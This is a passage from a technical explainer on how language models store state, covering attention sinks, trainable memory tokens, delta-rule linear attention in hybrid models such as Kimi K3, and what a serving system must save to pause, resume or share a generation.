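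The formula suggests why such a constant might help. Suppose a head output has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with v, and γ is 3, as for Qwen2.5-Omni. The part along v grows from 0.5 to 2, then falls to 0.92 after rescaling, while the perpendicular part shrinks from 0.87 to 0.40. The method reduces the other content of heads whose outputs already partly align with v, much as stronger attention to the sink would. This fits the view that sinks rescale heads or switch them off.

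Yoo and colleagues also used the sink's query to choose which video and audio tokens to keep. Keeping the 20 per cent with the highest attention scores gave 71.38 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.91 per cent for the full input, whereas random selection lowered accuracy. A fixed query can select informative tokens if their keys are distinctive, but the information about the video is then in those keys, not in the sink.

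### Tokens designed as memory

These methods put content into a position that the model learned to use when it was empty. A model can also learn from the start to use extra tokens as memory. The Memory Transformer of Burtsev, Kuratov and colleagues (2020) places trainable tokens in front of the text. With bidirectional attention, these tokens can collect information from the whole text, and the text tokens can retrieve it in later layers.

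A causal model needs a different arrangement, because tokens at the front can't attend to the text after them. The *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022), by Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev, divides a long text into segments and puts memory tokens at both ends of each one:

1. The tokens at the front contain the memory from the previous segment, and the words of the current segment can attend to them.
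2. The tokens at the end can attend to the old memory and to all the words, so they can compute an updated version.
3. The final states of the end tokens become the front tokens of the next segment.

The front tokens occupy the same position as a sink, but their content comes from earlier text. Training also backpropagates the error through the memory across several segments, so the model is trained directly to store what later segments need. An ordinary BOS token can't be trained to store information about the prompt, because its state can't depend on the prompt under any setting of the weights.

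### A state that changes with every token

Current hybrid models rewrite their memory much more often. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, describes one with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 24 use ordinary attention with a growing cache. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Kimi Linear* (2025). Other developers have adopted the design. For example, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses it in 36 of 48 layers.

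In these layers, each head keeps a single matrix S in place of a list of keys and values. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of a server for language models, gives the update for token t as

Sₜ = (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

and the head reads the matrix with its query:

oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

The update has two steps. Each entry of αₜ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks one row of the old matrix, which lets the model forget some channels faster than others. The model then looks up what the shrunken matrix returns for the current key, r = (Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁)ᵀ kₜ, and corrects it towards the new value. If the key has length 1, looking up the same key afterwards returns

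(1 − βₜ) r + βₜ vₜ

With βₜ = 1 the new value replaces the old one, and with βₜ = 0 nothing is written.

Consider again the running total of three payments, which goes from 12 to 42 to 50. Suppose that the model writes each total under the same key and that nothing decays:

| Total written | Simple addition | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 42 | 54 | 42 | 24 |
| 50 | 104 | 50 | 37 |

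The earliest linear-attention layers used simple addition, which mixes all three totals. With β = 1, the matrix works like a variable in an ordinary program. A key-value cache can't work this way.

The fixed size limits how many keys the memory can keep completely separate. In K3, each head's matrix is 128 by 128, so the limit is 128 keys. When two keys are 60 degrees apart, looking up one also returns half of the other's value. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) describes editing such a memory without scrambling what it already holds as a central difficulty. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that one number, β, still controls the whole edit, even though each channel has its own rate of forgetting.

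Decay also reduces the influence of early tokens. A channel that keeps 99 per cent of its content per token retains about 0.004 per cent after 1,000 tokens, and one that keeps 99.9 per cent retains 37 per cent. Entries in a key-value cache don't fade in this way.

The four tests for stored state separate the designs clearly:

| State | Varies with the input | Holds outside information | Later computation uses that information | Can be rewritten |
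|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BOS entry | No | No | No, there is none | No |
| BOS entry with BOS Summary | Yes | Yes | Possible but not isolated | No, written once |
| Recurrent memory tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes, the only link between segments | Once per segment |
| Kimi Delta Attention state | Yes | Yes | Yes, the main link between tokens in its layers | At every token |

The last row follows from the architecture, because without its state matrices, a Kimi Delta Attention layer could pass information between tokens only through convolutions over neighbouring tokens. The table doesn't show which facts a trained model keeps in those matrices.

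K3 is still a causal model, so its first token's entries in the 24 ordinary attention layers are as constant as in any other causal model. It is unclear whether that token remains a strong sink. Those layers have output gates, which reduced sinks in earlier models, but *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that Moonshot published benchmark scores for K3 and no measurements of sinks.

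### Pausing and resuming a generation

The type of state also determines what a system must save when it pauses a generation. With an ordinary transformer, the text and the model are enough, because running the model over the text again rebuilds the whole cache, apart from small rounding differences. Saving the cache just makes resuming faster. The BOS entry can be rebuilt without the text, because it is the same in every conversation. A system that picks words at random must also save the state of its random number generator to continue with exactly the same words.

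Dropping old tokens makes an exact restart harder. In StreamingLLM, the remaining cache entries still reflect the dropped tokens, so rerunning only the remaining tokens would give different entries. An exact restart needs either the saved cache, or the complete text plus a record of when each token was dropped.

BOS Summary requires a record of where the prompt ended, because if a system applied the edit again to the prompt and the unfinished answer together, BOS would also attend to the answer and end up in a different state. If the user sends a second message, leaving BOS unchanged keeps a summary of the first message only. Updating it would change the cached entries of later tokens in the layers above the edit, so the model would have to recompute them. Two conversations with the same system prompt but different questions can share cached entries only in the lower layers.

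A system with recurrent memory can save the memory tokens and the unfinished segment. To rebuild the memory from the text instead, it has to process all the segments in order, with the same boundaries.

K3 needs both its matrices and the cache of its ordinary attention layers. According to SGLang, the matrices take about 54 MB per conversation on each of eight processors, however long the text is. The cache takes about 27 KB per token on each processor, so it outgrows the matrices after about 2,000 tokens and reaches about 27 GB at one million. A system can rebuild both from the text, but once a write with β = 1 has erased part of a matrix, the system can't recover the earlier version from the later one.

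Two requests that both begin with the tokens A, B and C can share cache entries, but they can't update the same state matrix, because the next token of one request would overwrite the state the other needs. SGLang therefore stores the matrix after C as a read-only checkpoint and gives each request its own copy to modify.
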